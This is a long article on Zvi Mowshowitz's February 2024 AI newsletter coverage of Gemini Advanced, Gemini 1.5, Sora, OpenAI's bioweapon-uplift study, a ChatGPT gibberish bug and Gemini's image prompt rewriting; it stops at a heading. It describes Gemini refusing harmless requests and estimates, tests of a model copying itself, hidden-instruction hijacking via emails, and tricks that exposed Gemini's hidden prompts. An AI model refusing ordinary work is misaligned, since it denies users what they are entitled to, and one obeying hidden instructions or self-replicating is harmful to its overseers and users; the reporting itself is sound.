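# Zvi Mowshowitz's AI Roundups of February 2024: Gemini 1.5, Sora and Gemini's Images

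## The weekly roundups and the first half of February 2024

Zvi Mowshowitz is an American writer on artificial intelligence and a former professional player of the card game Magic: The Gathering. In his newsletter, *Don't Worry About the Vase*, he publishes a long weekly post, numbered from "AI #1", that collects the week's AI news and gives his opinion of nearly every item. He thinks AI may well kill everyone, but he also uses it every day and likes a good deal of it. His posts from February 2024 reflect both attitudes. That month, Google released two new models and then had to stop its image generator from making pictures of people, while OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, showed a video generator called Sora.

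Mowshowitz publishes the newsletter on Substack and copies his posts to WordPress and to LessWrong, a forum whose members have long argued about the dangers of advanced AI. Some of the sharpest criticism of him appears in the comments on LessWrong. He is also a regular guest on the podcast Cognitive Revolution, where *Is o3 AGI?*, an episode about a 2025 OpenAI model, was his ninth appearance, a record for the show. The roundups ran at least into early 2026. *AI #157*, which covers an AI summit in India and a new Claude model from the company Anthropic, would date from 26 February 2026 if the roundups appeared strictly weekly. In *AI #155*, two weeks earlier, he was still using headings from 2024.

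### How he builds a roundup

The contents list of *AI #50* (2024) has nineteen entries, most of which recur from week to week. The first two are "Language Models Offer Mundane Utility" and "Language Models Don't Offer Mundane Utility". Mundane utility is Mowshowitz's phrase for the everyday usefulness of present AI systems. The next entries cover image generation, deepfakes and lost jobs, then job openings, product launches, company news and speculation. "The Quest for Sane Regulation" covers policy. It is followed by entries on the week's podcasts and the state of the public argument, and by "Aligning a Dumber Than Human Intelligence is Still Difficult". Entries near the end cover people who worry about AI killing everyone and people who don't, and the last entry is for jokes.

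Under each heading he usually links or pastes something and then responds to it, in anything from a line to several paragraphs. Often he argues that the story is not what it seems. That week, he covered an Indian state that had stopped the pensions of 63,353 old people, claiming that some of them were dead, and later found that 44,050 of them were eligible. The press blamed AI, but Mowshowitz thought it sounded more like a database and suspected local officials of trying to get people off the rolls. He also makes forecasts in passing. In the same post, he predicted that worries about faked audio and video would prove overblown for the 2024 election.

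He writes companion posts on single subjects between roundups. LessWrong dates AI #50 to Thursday 8 February, and the dates of the other roundups below follow from the Thursday schedule.

- **1 February:** AI #49, on OpenAI's biological-threat study.
- **8 February:** *AI #50*, on the launch of Gemini Advanced.
- **15 February:** AI #51, on Sam Altman's chip plan, and *The Third Gemini*, a review of Gemini Advanced that Mowshowitz forgot to copy to LessWrong until the following week.
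- **Week of 19 February:** *The One and a Half Gemini*, on Gemini 1.5, which Google announced within half an hour of his sending out the previous review; *Sora What*; and *Gemini Has a Problem*, on the image generator.
- **22 February:** AI #52.
- **Last week of February:** *The Gemini Incident Continues*.
- **29 February:** AI #53.

### Some terms

A language model is a neural network trained on a very large amount of text to predict what comes next. It reads and writes in tokens, which are often pieces of words, though Google's *Our next-generation model* notes that they can also be parts of images, video, audio or code. The context window is the number of tokens the model can take into account at once. Gemini 1.0, the generation on sale in early February, had a context window of 32,000 tokens. That is about 22,000 words at Google's rate of roughly seven words to ten tokens, much less than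 a novel.

Training a model only to predict text produces a base model, which continues text but doesn't behave like an assistant. Fine-tuning is further training that shapes the model's behaviour, often using human ratings. An item in AI #50 shows how much this can change a model. The researcher David Rozado gave political questionnaires to a range of models and found that the base models were in the exact centre, while the versions that companies had fine-tuned and released leaned left-libertarian. Mowshowitz took this to mean that raters reliably reward such answers, whatever the company's owner might prefer.

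Fine-tuning also teaches a model to refuse some requests. A false refusal is the refusal of a harmless request. Alignment, in the broad sense, means getting an AI system to pursue what its makers or users intend. Existential risk is the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Mowshowitz cares most about existential risk, and this affects how he interprets even small product news.

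### GPT-4 and biological threats

AI #49 led with a test of whether GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, makes it easier to work out how to create a biological threat. OpenAI had published the study, *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), the day before ("LLM" stands for large language model). According to DailyAI's *OpenAI says GPT-4 could help you make a bioweapon, maybe* (2024), the company recruited 50 biology experts with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 student-level participants. Some could use only the internet, while the rest could also use GPT-4. Everyone worked alone for at most five hours. On a scale from 0 to 10, experts with GPT-4 scored an average of 0.88 points higher across five measures than experts without it, and the students gained less. OpenAI judged the differences not statistically significant and described the effect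 as "at most a mild uplift", too small to be conclusive.

Mowshowitz did not accept the reassurance. He wrote that the experts had improved across the board, and that a sample too small to confirm the improvement did not mean there was none. He thought the study should be run again with more people. He added that the participants had little skill with GPT-4, and proposed pairing each of them with an OpenAI employee who could get the most out of it. Still, he considered the help that GPT-4 gave harmless for now, and he credited the think tank RAND for publishing its own negative result, that current models were no better than a search engine for planning such an attack. He worried about how later models would do on the same test.

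A week later, AI #50 covered a critique of the statistics by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. Anyone who makes many comparisons will find some "significant" differences by luck. With ten independent comparisons and the usual threshold of 5%, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The Bonferroni correction reduces this risk by dividing the threshold by the number of comparisons, which for ten comparisons lowers it to 0.5%. OpenAI had applied the correction and said so in a footnote. Marcus replied that the correction is meant to stop fishing expeditions, in which researchers search their data for anything publishable. OpenAI, he argued, had asked only one question, and the people with GPT-4 did better in virtually every condition.

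Mowshowitz agreed and found the case odd. Researchers usually hope for a positive result, and the correction guards against their wishful thinking. These researchers did not want a positive result, so the correction favored the outcome they preferred. He still thought Marcus was more alarmed than the numbers justified.

The critics have the better argument about the correction. Bonferroni is strictest when the outcomes are correlated, as the scores of the same people on related tasks tend to be, and in a safety test a missed danger is worse than a false alarm. Without the correction, though, the results show only that GPT-4 probably raised the scores. Walsh (2024), who reviewed the dispute in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, observed that the experiment measured people's access to information and not their ability to make anything, so even "mild uplift" might be an overstatement. Other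 limits could have led the study to understate the risk. *OpenAI report also finds no effect of current LLMs on viability*, a summary on LessWrong, lists several that OpenAI had conceded, including that GPT-4 had no access to tools and that the participants could not work in groups. No one had settled how much help would count as a threat, either.

Mowshowitz was right to treat the 2024 result as an early measurement of a risk that would grow with later models. In June 2025 OpenAI executives said they expected some successors of the o3 model to reach the company's high-risk class for biology, as Fortune (2025) reported. OpenAI then put ChatGPT Agent, which browses the web and runs code, in that class. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Risky Business* takes this to mean that OpenAI saw a risk of the system giving meaningful help to novices.

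### Gemini Advanced

Just before Mowshowitz finished AI #50, Google renamed its chatbot Bard as Gemini and opened a paid version, Gemini Advanced, which ran its largest model, Gemini Ultra 1.0. It cost $19.99 a month, about what OpenAI charged for ChatGPT with GPT-4, and the first two months were free, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Good Is Google Gemini Advanced?*

Mowshowitz had tried Gemini Advanced before release and liked it. He thought the underlying model was better than GPT-4 and excellent at code, explanations and questions of fact. He made it his default for most queries, though he planned to pay for both services. His main complaint was the refusals. Gemini would politely decline, or explain how to do a task when he wanted it done. It was especially likely to refuse to give estimates. He compared it to a doctor who says it could be cancer but won't say whether the chance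 is 1% or 90%. Rough probabilities were much of what he wanted from a chatbot, so he took those questions elsewhere. He expected Gemini to remain good at normal requests and fairly locked down for people with other requests, at least until OpenAI released GPT-5.

Few people shared his enthusiasm. For *The Third Gemini* he gathered other users' verdicts and ran two polls, in which many more people preferred GPT-4 than Gemini, though a majority saw at least rough parity. Individual users' tests had mixed results. A programmer reran the past week's GPT-4 requests on Gemini and preferred Gemini's answer in 22 of 26 cases. A Reddit user who compared the two for several days judged GPT-4 better in five categories, including reasoning and coding, and Gemini better in four. Mowshowitz kept his own preference, though he conceded that it looked "quirky".

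The most damaging evidence against Gemini Advanced came from trick questions. In the Monty Hall puzzle, a contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens another to reveal a goat, and the contestant does best to switch to the remaining door. Understanding AI's *Gemini Advanced is not that advanced* changed the puzzle so that the host opens both of the other doors and reveals two goats, so the car must be behind the contestant's own door. Gemini still gave the textbook answer of switching, while ChatGPT's answer took the change into account.

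Mowshowitz defended failures of this kind by arguing that people normally mention a detail because it matters, so a model that has learned this pattern will do well with sincere users and badly with testers who plant irrelevant facts. In one video test, Gemini got a question about cars owned today and cars sold last year wrong. When the same tester tried a question with step-by-step instructions, Gemini got it right reliably and ChatGPT only half the time. Mowshowitz said he would rather have the right answer when he was trying to get it than when he was trying to trick the bot. That fits his own use, which was mostly simple queries and hardly any code. It is weaker as a general defence, because a sincere user can also have a problem that differs in one respect from a famous one, and the model will give the answer to the famous one.

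### Altman's seven trillion dollars

The lead story of AI #51 began with a Wall Street Journal report that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was seeking up to $7 trillion for a vast expansion of the world's chip factories and the energy supply to run the chips. He was talking to investors including the government of the United Arab Emirates. Fortune (2024) put $7 trillion at 13 times the world's chip sales in 2023.

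Mowshowitz had been dismissive of the idea the week before, when Altman wrote that the world needed more AI infrastructure than anyone was planning to build. "Need is a strong word", he answered, and asked at what point such a venture would conflict with OpenAI's non-profit mission. Once the plan had a number attached, he thought the conflict was plain. His argument depends on the idea of a compute overhang, a stock of computing power much larger than current AI systems use. If someone then finds a better method, they can apply all of that power at once, and AI may jump in ability faster than anyone can make it safe. In February 2023 Altman had used this as a reason for OpenAI to hurry, arguing that if advanced AI were built soon, while chips were scarce, the scarcity would keep progress gradual.

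Mowshowitz concluded that Altman's plan to make chips plentiful invalidated "the entire justification for OpenAI's strategy", since OpenAI could not cite the danger of too much hardware as a reason to rush while Altman sought to multiply the world's investment in hardware. The journalist Garrison Lovely reached the same conclusion independently in *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety*, and a reader posted Mowshowitz's passage beneath it. Mowshowitz thought the location made the plan worse, and wrote that the United States would be "utterly insane" to let the factories go to the Emirates. He also disliked Altman's remark that critics could grind to secure our collective future or write Substacks, as Mowshowitz does, about why it would fail.

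Lovely's readers offered defences of Altman. One was the moral argument that a person who gives more weight to people now alive than to distant generations can reasonably accept more risk to get the benefits of AI sooner. Another was that chips don't pile up if they go into use as they leave the factory, so developers meet failures step by step as their systems grow. This second argument has some force while AI improves mainly through added hardware, but much less if someone finds a better algorithm, because the extra chips will still be there to run it.

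A commenter on AI #51 objected instead to Mowshowitz's unqualified statement that Altman "wants" to build chip factories in the Emirates. The commenter said that people could know only what Altman says he wants, and that Altman is good at persuasion. Mowshowitz had remarked in the same post that Altman lets everyone see what they want to see. The evidence was thinner than the commenter allowed, because the Journal relied on unnamed sources, and Robert Wright's NonZero Newsletter points out that the figure of five to seven trillion came from only one of them.

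That is a good reason to distrust the number and any description of Altman based on it. It weakens the overhang argument less, because that argument requires only a large increase in chips. Lovely predicted that Altman would never raise seven trillion dollars, but estimated that one percent of that sum would nearly double the previous year's spending on chip-making equipment. In 2025, Lovely returned to his essay to note that OpenAI had secured computing deals worth up to $1.5 trillion.

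## 15 February: Gemini 1.5 and Sora

On 15 February 2024 Google announced Gemini 1.5 Pro, a language model that could take in some 700,000 words at once. Hours later, OpenAI showed Sora, which makes videos of up to a minute from a written description. In his posts on the two, Mowshowitz argued that people were paying too little attention to Gemini 1.5 and expecting too much of Sora.

### Gemini 1.5 Pro

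Google described 1.5 Pro as a mid-size model that performed about as well as Gemini 1.0 Ultra, the model behind Gemini Advanced, while using less computing power. Gemini Advanced had been on sale for only a week. Mowshowitz called the timing "truly bizarre" and wrote that he could feel the acceleration.

Google credited part of the saving to a design called mixture of experts. In an ordinary transformer, the kind of neural network behind most language models, every token passes through the whole network. A mixture-of-experts model has many smaller sub-networks, called experts, and a component called a router picks a few of them to process each token. If a layer has sixteen experts of equal size and the router picks two, the layer does an eighth of the computation needed to run all sixteen, but it can still store what all sixteen have learned. These numbers are only an illustration, as Google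 did not publish its own. Mowshowitz believed that GPT-4 probably used the same design.

The context window attracted more attention. Google planned a standard window of 128,000 tokens, gave a limited group of developers and businesses one million, and had tested ten million in research. The programmer Willison (2024) estimated that a million tokens could hold about seven novels. The model samples one frame per second of video and converts each into about 258 tokens. An hour of video therefore takes about 928,800 tokens (3,600 × 258), which leaves about 71,000 of the million for the question and answer. The model misses anything that happens entirely between two sampled frames.

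A long context window is of little use if the model misses most of the text in it. The usual test is whether a model can retrieve one sentence, the "needle", hidden in a long text. Gemini 1.5 Pro did so 99% of the time in texts of up to a million tokens. Google's technical report added a harder version in which the model had to retrieve 100 hidden facts. Gemini did better than GPT-4 Turbo on short texts, and its performance stayed fairly steady up to a million tokens. GPT-4 Turbo's performance fell more quickly as texts got longer, and its window was limited to 128,000 tokens.

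Google also tested whether the model could learn a language from what it had just read. The language was Kalamang, which has fewer than 200 speakers in western New Guinea and almost no presence online, so the model could hardly have learned it in training. Without help, its translations were close to random. Google then put a grammar book and a word list into the context window and asked for translations from English. It scored them with chrF, which rates a translation from 0 to 100 by how many short runs of letters it shares with a reference version. Gemini scored 58.3, against 45.8 for the best earlier model and 57.0 for a person who had studied the same materials. Gemini had plainly learned a good deal of Kalamang from the book, though a lead of 1.3 points on a measure of shared letters doesn't show that it translated better than the person. Oddly, the second half of the grammar book barely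 helped, as Mowshowitz noted in a later post, *The Gemini 1.5 Report*.

### "Sleeping on" long context

Mowshowitz had used the model for only a few days and relied mostly on other people's trials. One tester planted two anachronisms in *The Great Gatsby*. GPT-4 missed them, and Anthropic's Claude found them but invented others. Gemini found both but also flagged the "Swastika Holding Company", which is in Fitzgerald's original. A commenter pointed out that the swastika was a fashionable symbol in the 1920s. Another tester got a summary of a long video within a minute, but it had the final outcome wrong. Some people were impressed by that summary and others weren't, and Mowshowitz thought both groups were right. He also warned that he had seen one glowing review only because the head of Google DeepMind had shared it.

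He argued that three changes were coming and that people were "sleeping on all of them", distracted by Sora and the trouble with Gemini's images. Context windows were growing, answers as good as GPT-4's were becoming as cheap as GPT-3.5's, and Google was about to have a better free chatbot than OpenAI. He cared more about recall than about the size of the context window. In earlier models, recall got worse as the window filled up, so sensible users stayed well below the limit, whereas Gemini seemed able to use much of its million tokens. People could then hand over whole documents or screen recordings without explaining the background.

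The forecast about price came true within months, when Google released Gemini 1.5 Flash, a smaller and much cheaper model. It ranked ninth on a leaderboard where people vote on chatbots' answers, not far below a GPT-4 model from the start of that year. Very long context windows also spread to other companies' models. In 2025 OpenAI gave GPT-4.1 a window of a million tokens, and Anthropic offered the same with Claude Sonnet 4. But these windows mattered to fewer people than Mowshowitz's first post implied. In *The Gemini 1.5 Report* he judged that only a tiny minority of uses needed a large part of the window.

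Google gained free users, but it did not become the default he had thought it might become. In October 2025 its parent company, Alphabet, reported more than 650 million monthly users of the Gemini app. That month Altman claimed 800 million weekly users for ChatGPT.

Mowshowitz's complaint about Gemini 1.5 concerned safety. He summed up the technical report's safety section as "we followed our procedure", with no further detail on the methods. Google's updated version was fuller, but next to the items on red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), outside evaluations and internal checks, he wrote "Where are the results?" Google gave some results further on. In tests of whether the model could spread copies of itself, it completed 56% of the intermediate steps but no task from start to finish. Google also admitted that the model was easy to hijack with instructions hidden in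 material such as emails. Mowshowitz was content with the testing for a model of this strength but worried that the same process might not be enough for stronger ones.

### How Sora makes a video

OpenAI outlined Sora's method in *Video generation models as world simulators* (2024) but withheld the details of the model. A raw video contains far too many pixels to process directly, so one network first compresses it in both space and time into a smaller numerical version. Sora works entirely on these compressed videos, and a decoder turns its results back into pixels.

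Sora then cuts the compressed video into patches, each covering a small area of the picture for a short time. It uses patches as a language model uses tokens. A still image is a video with one frame, so Sora could learn from both images and videos.

Sora is a diffusion transformer. In training, OpenAI added random noise to the patches and had a transformer predict the clean originals, guided by the text description. To make a new video, the model starts from patches of pure noise and removes the noise in steps. Because a transformer can relate any patch to any other, it can use the start of a clip when generating the end. William Peebles and Saining Xie had introduced this design for images in 2022, and Peebles later co-led Sora. A commenter on Mowshowitz's post considered the design the most important thing OpenAI had disclosed, while Mowshowitz had picked out the fact that OpenAI did not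 crop its videos.

Earlier systems had usually cut their training videos to one standard length and shape. OpenAI kept the original sizes for Sora and compared it with a version of the model trained on square crops. The cropped version sometimes showed only part of its subject, while Sora framed scenes better. Users could also choose the shape of a new video by arranging the starting noise in a grid of that shape.

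Training Sora also required good descriptions of the videos, so OpenAI trained a separate model to write detailed captions and ran it on every video in the training set. When a user typed a short request, a GPT model expanded it into a long, similarly detailed caption and passed it to Sora. This step is called prompt rewriting, and Google's image generator used it too.

OpenAI compared samples from different stages of training, using the same prompt and starting noise, and found that quality rose markedly with more computing power. Mowshowitz wrote that OpenAI had "pressed the scaling button super hard", and he presumed it had made other improvements that it wasn't discussing.

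### The argument over physics

OpenAI made the larger claim that Sora had begun to simulate the world. On its launch page, it called the model a foundation for systems that "understand and simulate the real world", a capability it said would be a milestone on the way to artificial general intelligence. As evidence, it cited abilities that no one had built in. When the camera moved, people and objects kept their places in three-dimensional space. They were often still there after being hidden behind something, and a painter's strokes stayed on the canvas. If the caption mentioned the video game Minecraft, Sora drew the game's world and controlled the player.

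Sora also made errors that could not appear in filmed video. OpenAI conceded that it got shattering glass wrong and that food did not always change when someone ate it. DeepLearning.AI's *Generated Video Gets Real(er)* pointed out that in a demonstration of two pirate ships fighting inside a cup of coffee, the rim of the cup rises out of the waves after the camera has moved past it.

Jim Fan, an Nvidia researcher, called Sora a "data-driven physics engine" and thought OpenAI had probably included footage from a game engine in the training data. Gary Marcus, who had criticized the statistics in OpenAI's biological-threat study, kept pointing out errors in Sora's physics. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, had said only days earlier that no one knew how to make video like this. After Sora appeared, he maintained that realistic video did not show that a model understood the physical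 world, and that his own approach, which predicts abstract features of a scene instead of its pixels, was better. Yishan Wong, a former chief executive of Reddit, replied to the critics that people mostly rely on "folk physics" too.

Mowshowitz sided with Wong. He told Marcus to cut it out, mocked LeCun for not changing his mind, and guessed that human dreams, if anyone could film them, would look far less realistic than Sora's videos. But he disagreed with the technology executive Stephen Balaban, who called Sora the strongest evidence yet that scaling alone would lead to general intelligence. Mowshowitz said Sora had hardly changed his own view.

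Wong's point is a good answer to Marcus, since errors don't show that a model knows nothing about how objects behave. It is a weaker answer to LeCun, because a network might learn what events usually look like and still be unable to work out what would follow from an action it had never seen. Better-looking videos would not reveal the difference. A commenter on Mowshowitz's post suggested a better test, in which the model starts from a real frame seen by a robot, predicts what comes next, and is corrected against what actually happens. With enough data, the commenter argued, the model's folk physics would become real physics for the situations the robot meets.

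OpenAI has since moved somewhat in that direction. It claimed that Sora 2, released in September 2025, obeyed the laws of physics much better and no longer violated them to produce the result a user had asked for. When it closed the product six months later, it kept the research team working on simulating the world for robots.

### The forecasts about video

Mowshowitz's boldest forecast was that "by 2025" Sora and its rivals would be nowhere near making anything a sane person would want to watch. OpenAI opened Sora to paying ChatGPT subscribers in December 2024, with clips of at most 20 seconds. One of his readers later described the users of that first site's feed as a community that made videos and borrowed each other's prompts, which suggests that few came just to watch. If "by 2025" meant the start of the year, he was about right.

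He was wrong if it meant the end. OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025) compared the original Sora to GPT-1, OpenAI's first and very limited language model. The new version added matching speech and sound. It came with an app that had an endless feed of short AI videos and let people put themselves and their friends in them. The app topped Apple's download chart and reached a million downloads faster than ChatGPT had, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026). The technology analyst Ben Thompson was unenthusiastic at first, but a week later, in Stratechery's *Sora, AI Bicycles, and Meta Disruption*, he admitted that his first impressions had been "so off base". He quoted the writer M.G. Siegler, who had liked Sora immediately and found some of the videos hilarious.

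Mowshowitz was more accurate about the Sora app than he had been about the technology. In *Sora and The Big Bright Screen Slop Machine* (2025) he praised the new model as excellent but predicted that people would tire of the feed. He expected the app to fade as the social networks Google+ and Clubhouse had, only faster. By January 2026 downloads had fallen 45%. In March OpenAI announced that it would close Sora, and the app and website shut on 26 April. OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* gave 24 September as the date when other companies' software would lose access. Disney's deal to license more than 200 characters and invest $1 billion in OpenAI also collapsed.

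OpenAI shut down Sora partly because of boredom and partly to free up computing power. The Decoder's *OpenAI sets two stage Sora shutdown with app closing April 2026* explains that Sora used a great deal of it when every leading AI company was short, and that OpenAI wanted it for coding tools and business customers. An executive quoted in Understanding AI's *OpenAI is shutting down Sora, its AI video app* warned against being "distracted by side quests". Mowshowitz had already remarked in 2024 that even 50 cents a minute would be a lot for anyone who needed many attempts to get a usable clip.

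OpenAI's choice also fits his ranking of what would be useful. He expected text to stay dominant, followed by text combined with audio and other media, then images, with video last. The ranking may not hold outside OpenAI, because Google and xAI carried on with video. In October 2026 The Information's *Utopai Becomes a Unicorn as Video AI Takes Off* described the field as "enjoying a quiet renaissance". Sora may return. OpenAI was in talks that month with a startup that makes AI video for filmmakers. Its founders are Peebles, the Hollywood executive Jeffrey Katzenberg and Sujay Jaswa, a former finance chief of Dropbox. According to 智东西's *OpenAI弃子变棋子，Sora借初创公司复活* (2026), the startup would adapt Sora and sell it as a professional tool, and OpenAI would get shares in the startup. The two companies had not settled whether the startup would receive the model's weights, the numbers that make up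 the trained network.

His forecast that fakes would be fairly easy to spot has held up less well. In 2024 he saw Gemini 1.5 pick out inconsistencies in a Sora clip, and he expected software to stay good at this for some time. By October 2025 he no longer assumed that a video on his own Twitter feed was real. People made Sora videos of Michael Jackson and Martin Luther King Jr. doing outlandish things, and AP (2026) reported that OpenAI cracked down only after protests from families and an actors' union. Sora watermarked its videos, but the Prindle Institute, an ethics centre, found them spreading on other sites with the mark removed. This shows that ordinary viewers can't rely on their eyes, though not that detection software fails. Most viewers don't run a detector on what they scroll past.

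Mowshowitz expected AI video to have little effect on Netflix for a while, and his gut feeling was that it would help Netflix's competitors more. Netflix's shares dipped a few percent when Sora 2 came out, and he presumed that the release was the cause, but a small fall on one day is weak evidence. *Netflix Says GenAI Was Used On Around 300 Titles In 2026* (Lang, 2026) reports that the company had used generative AI on about 300 titles by the middle of 2026. Most of that work came after filming. *Netflix says it has used AI in over 300 titles* (Vivek, 2026) lists crowds, battles and environments among the results.

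Netflix was using AI to make difficult shots faster and more cheaply in productions that people still wrote and filmed. That is close to the use Mowshowitz had thought most plausible in 2024, when he wrote that AI would be good for making "tweaks possible and practical" and that almost no one would want much more. One of his commenters had instead predicted that within two years a team of five to ten people would make the equivalent of a $500 million Marvel film for under $1 million.

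## 20 to 23 February: ChatGPT's nonsense and Gemini's images

Mowshowitz titled AI #52, published on Thursday 22 February, "Oops". The post covered the week's two advances, Gemini 1.5 and Sora, and a failure at each of the companies behind them. ChatGPT had produced gibberish for part of a day, and Google had just stopped Gemini from making pictures of people. Mowshowitz hoped both failures would serve as warnings and thought it much better to meet such problems "now, when the stakes are low".

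### ChatGPT's gibberish

On the evening of Tuesday 20 February, ChatGPT began giving incoherent answers, some of which ended in long stretches of nonsense. One user asked GPT-4 how mattresses in East Asia differ from those in the West and reported that it had gone "absolutely nuts". Others got Thai poetry, or a mixture of Spanish and English. A line beginning "Yoga on a great repose than the neared note" became a joke on Twitter.

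OpenAI logged the first reports at 6:40 p.m. Eastern time. According to Gizmodo, the company declared the problem over at 11:14 the next morning, though its log now shows ChatGPT working normally from about 2:14 a.m. The fault therefore lasted between about seven and a half and sixteen and a half hours.

OpenAI's *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024) attributed the nonsense to a bug introduced by an update meant to improve the service. A language model gives a probability to each token that might come next. The software then picks one at random, with likelier tokens picked more often, and repeats the process. Each token has a number, and the bug made the picking step choose slightly wrong numbers, and so the wrong words. The error came from the inference kernels, the small programs that do a model's arithmetic on graphics chips (GPUs), and it appeared only on certain GPU configurations.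 A few wrong words can ruin a whole answer because the model reads its own output as context for the next word.

Before OpenAI explained the fault, the researcher known as Davidad guessed that the trained model was undamaged and that the problem was in sampling, the step that picks each word. He was right about that but wrong about the specific bug. Connor Leahy, a prominent campaigner on AI risk, took a darker view, calling language models "alien machine blobs wearing masks" and saying the mask could easily slip. OpenAI's account gives that view little support, since the fault was in the software around the model.

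Mowshowitz thought from the start that the cause might well be a typo or a wrong setting, but this didn't reassure him. Dumb mistakes happen, he wrote, and some have decided the fate of nations. One had been enough to make GPT-4 go crazy, and OpenAI had needed a day to fix it even though the error didn't make the system resist being fixed. The comparison with a system that does resist is speculative, but the point about ordinary bugs doesn't depend on it. Gibberish is also about the easiest fault to notice. If the same step had failed in a way that left the answers fluent but slightly worse, users would have had much less to report.

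### The images, day by day

Google had added image generation to its chatbot, then still called Bard, on 1 February. In *Bard's latest updates*, Google said the feature was free and available in English in most countries. It used an image model called Imagen 2, and Google promised filters against violent or sexual images and images of named people.

Gemini's trouble began on the same Tuesday evening as ChatGPT's. According to Slashdot's *Google Admits Gemini Is 'Missing the Mark' With Image Generation*, the post on X that first drew wide attention showed that requests for Australian, American, British and German women had all produced women with darker skin. Such women live in all four countries, so none of the pictures was wrong on its own, but the lack of any white women was odd. Morris (2024) reported in *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* that a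 former Google engineer had complained it was "embarrassingly hard" to get Gemini to acknowledge that white people exist.

On Wednesday the historical examples spread. The Washington Post's *Google takes down Gemini AI image generator* (2024) described one popular post in which a request for a portrait of a Founding Father returned a Native American man in a headdress, a Black man, an Asian man and another man with dark skin, all in colonial dress. The same account showed a Black woman as a Viking and an Indian woman as pope. The pictures that hurt Google most came from requests for a German soldier of 1943, which produced Black and Asian people in Nazi-era uniform. Elon Musk, who owns X and a rival AI company, joined the criticism, and the New York Post put one of the images on its front page.

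Jack Krawczyk, the Google director in charge of the Gemini app, replied that day, conceding inaccuracies in "some historical image generation depictions" and saying Google was fixing them immediately. Ars Technica's *Google's hidden AI diversity prompts lead to outcry over historically inaccurate images* (2024) printed his statement in full. He wrote that Google designed the feature to reflect its users around the world and would keep doing so for open-ended requests, such as a person walking a dog. Historical requests had "more nuance to them", he wrote, and Google would adjust for that.

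By Thursday morning Google had decided that adjusting was not enough, so it paused the generation of all pictures of people and promised an improved version soon. On Friday 23 February Prabhakar Raghavan, the senior vice president who ran Google's search engine, published an apology and an explanation.

It is hard to say how often Gemini got people wrong. Mowshowitz wrote that it did so "repeatedly and reliably", without tricks from the user. But shortly before the pause, a Washington Post reporter asked for a beautiful woman, a handsome man, an influencer, an engineer, a teacher and a gay couple, and got white people. The Associated Press reported in *Google says its AI image generator would sometimes overcompensate for diversity* that it could not verify which requests had produced the viral pictures. People also share the worst results and not the dull ones. Still, Google acknowledged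 the fault, and so many people produced similar pictures within two days that it can't have been very rare.

The Post partly defended the pictures, noting that several cardinals with a chance of becoming pope were Black Africans and that archaeologists have evidence of Black people in Viking-era Britain. These facts make a Black pope or a dark-skinned Viking less absurd than the critics supposed, but they don't defend the pictures of the Founding Fathers, whose faces are well known.

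### From request to picture

Gemini passed image requests to Imagen 2, which drew the pictures. Tom's Guide's *Google made Gemini an 'over cautious' middle manager* (2024) compares the chatbot to a manager who adds an interpretation to a request before handing it on. This step is called prompt rewriting. OpenAI used it for Sora to turn short requests into long captions, and in Gemini it also seems to have added words for race and gender.

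Developers have a reason to add such words. An image model learns which pictures usually go with which words, and it tends to produce the most common type even more often than it appears in the training data. If most photographs captioned "chief executive" show white men, nearly every chief executive the model generates may be a white man. Its images can therefore misrepresent reality more than the data did. The Post had found that Stable Diffusion XL, a free image model, showed only non-white and mostly dark-skinned people when prompted for someone receiving social services, though 63% of food stamp recipients in the United States were white.

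A chatbot also rarely has information about who is asking or whom they hope to see. Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini's people pictures* points out that offering several varied pictures makes it more likely that one will suit the user. Adding words to the request is also easier than cleaning up billions of captioned images before training or fine-tuning the model afterwards.

Suppose the chatbot has a standing instruction to add an ethnicity or a gender to every request for a picture of a person. A user types "a person walking a dog". The chatbot sends Imagen 2 several versions, perhaps "a South Asian woman walking a dog" and "a Black man walking a dog", and the user gets a mixture of people. Without the added words, the model might have drawn much the same person every time. Nothing in the request conflicts with those words, so they have the effect Google intended.

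If the user types "a medieval English king", the same instruction applies, so Imagen 2 receives something like "a South Asian medieval English king". It bases the crown and robes on the user's words and the face on the words the chatbot added. The historical error comes from the rewritten request, which the image model followed. Asking for a "historically accurate" king may not help, because the added words are still there. One user, whose post Morris reproduced, found that asking for more accuracy made the Founding Fathers less accurate.

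OpenAI had been adding such words since July 2022. Its announcement, which McKay quotes in *Why Google is Pausing Gemini's Ability to Generate Images*, limited the technique to requests that did not specify race or gender, like "firefighter". Under that rule, a request for a white firefighter would keep its meaning. But the rule would not reliably have worked for the medieval king, because the words "medieval English" only imply a race. Gemini also needed a check on whether the added words made sense in the setting. Ars Technica reported that OpenAI's early results had been awkward too, and that the company had improved its instructions over time while far fewer people were watching.

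### What Google confirmed

In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Raghavan (2024) confirmed that the feature used Imagen 2 and that Google had tuned it to show a range of people. He wrote that this tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". He did not explain how the tuning worked or mention prompt rewriting, and Google did not publish the instruction.

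The rest is inference, but the evidence is good. About two weeks before the pause, the AI specialist Peter Gostev posted a prompt on LinkedIn that made Gemini reveal the requests it was sending to the image model. McKay reports that Gostev saw Google's system explicitly adding different ethnicities. A commenter on Mowshowitz's post described another trick. If a user ended a request for a medieval English king with "with a sign that says", the chatbot's addition could appear after those words, and the image model would then paint it on the sign.

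A third clue came from a user who, according to Know Your Meme, asked Gemini for a picture of the founders of Fairchild Semiconductor. Gemini declined to draw them but offered a description with the "diverse ethnicities and genders you mentioned", though the user had mentioned none. The simplest explanation is that Gemini treated words from its instructions as the user's.

Margaret Mitchell, who once co-led Google's AI ethics team, suggested to the Post that Google might also have sorted the finished pictures. If the system made ten and displayed four, it could have moved pictures of people with darker skin to the front. Sorting alone can't explain why words appeared on a sign, but Google might have done both.

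A reporter for Tom's Guide tried to find the faulty step by sending similar requests about medieval England to ImageFX, another Google tool that used Imagen 2 but not the Gemini chatbot. The people in its images were historically plausible. The trial was small and informal, but it suggests that the fault lay in the chatbot's instructions rather than the image model.

### The refusals

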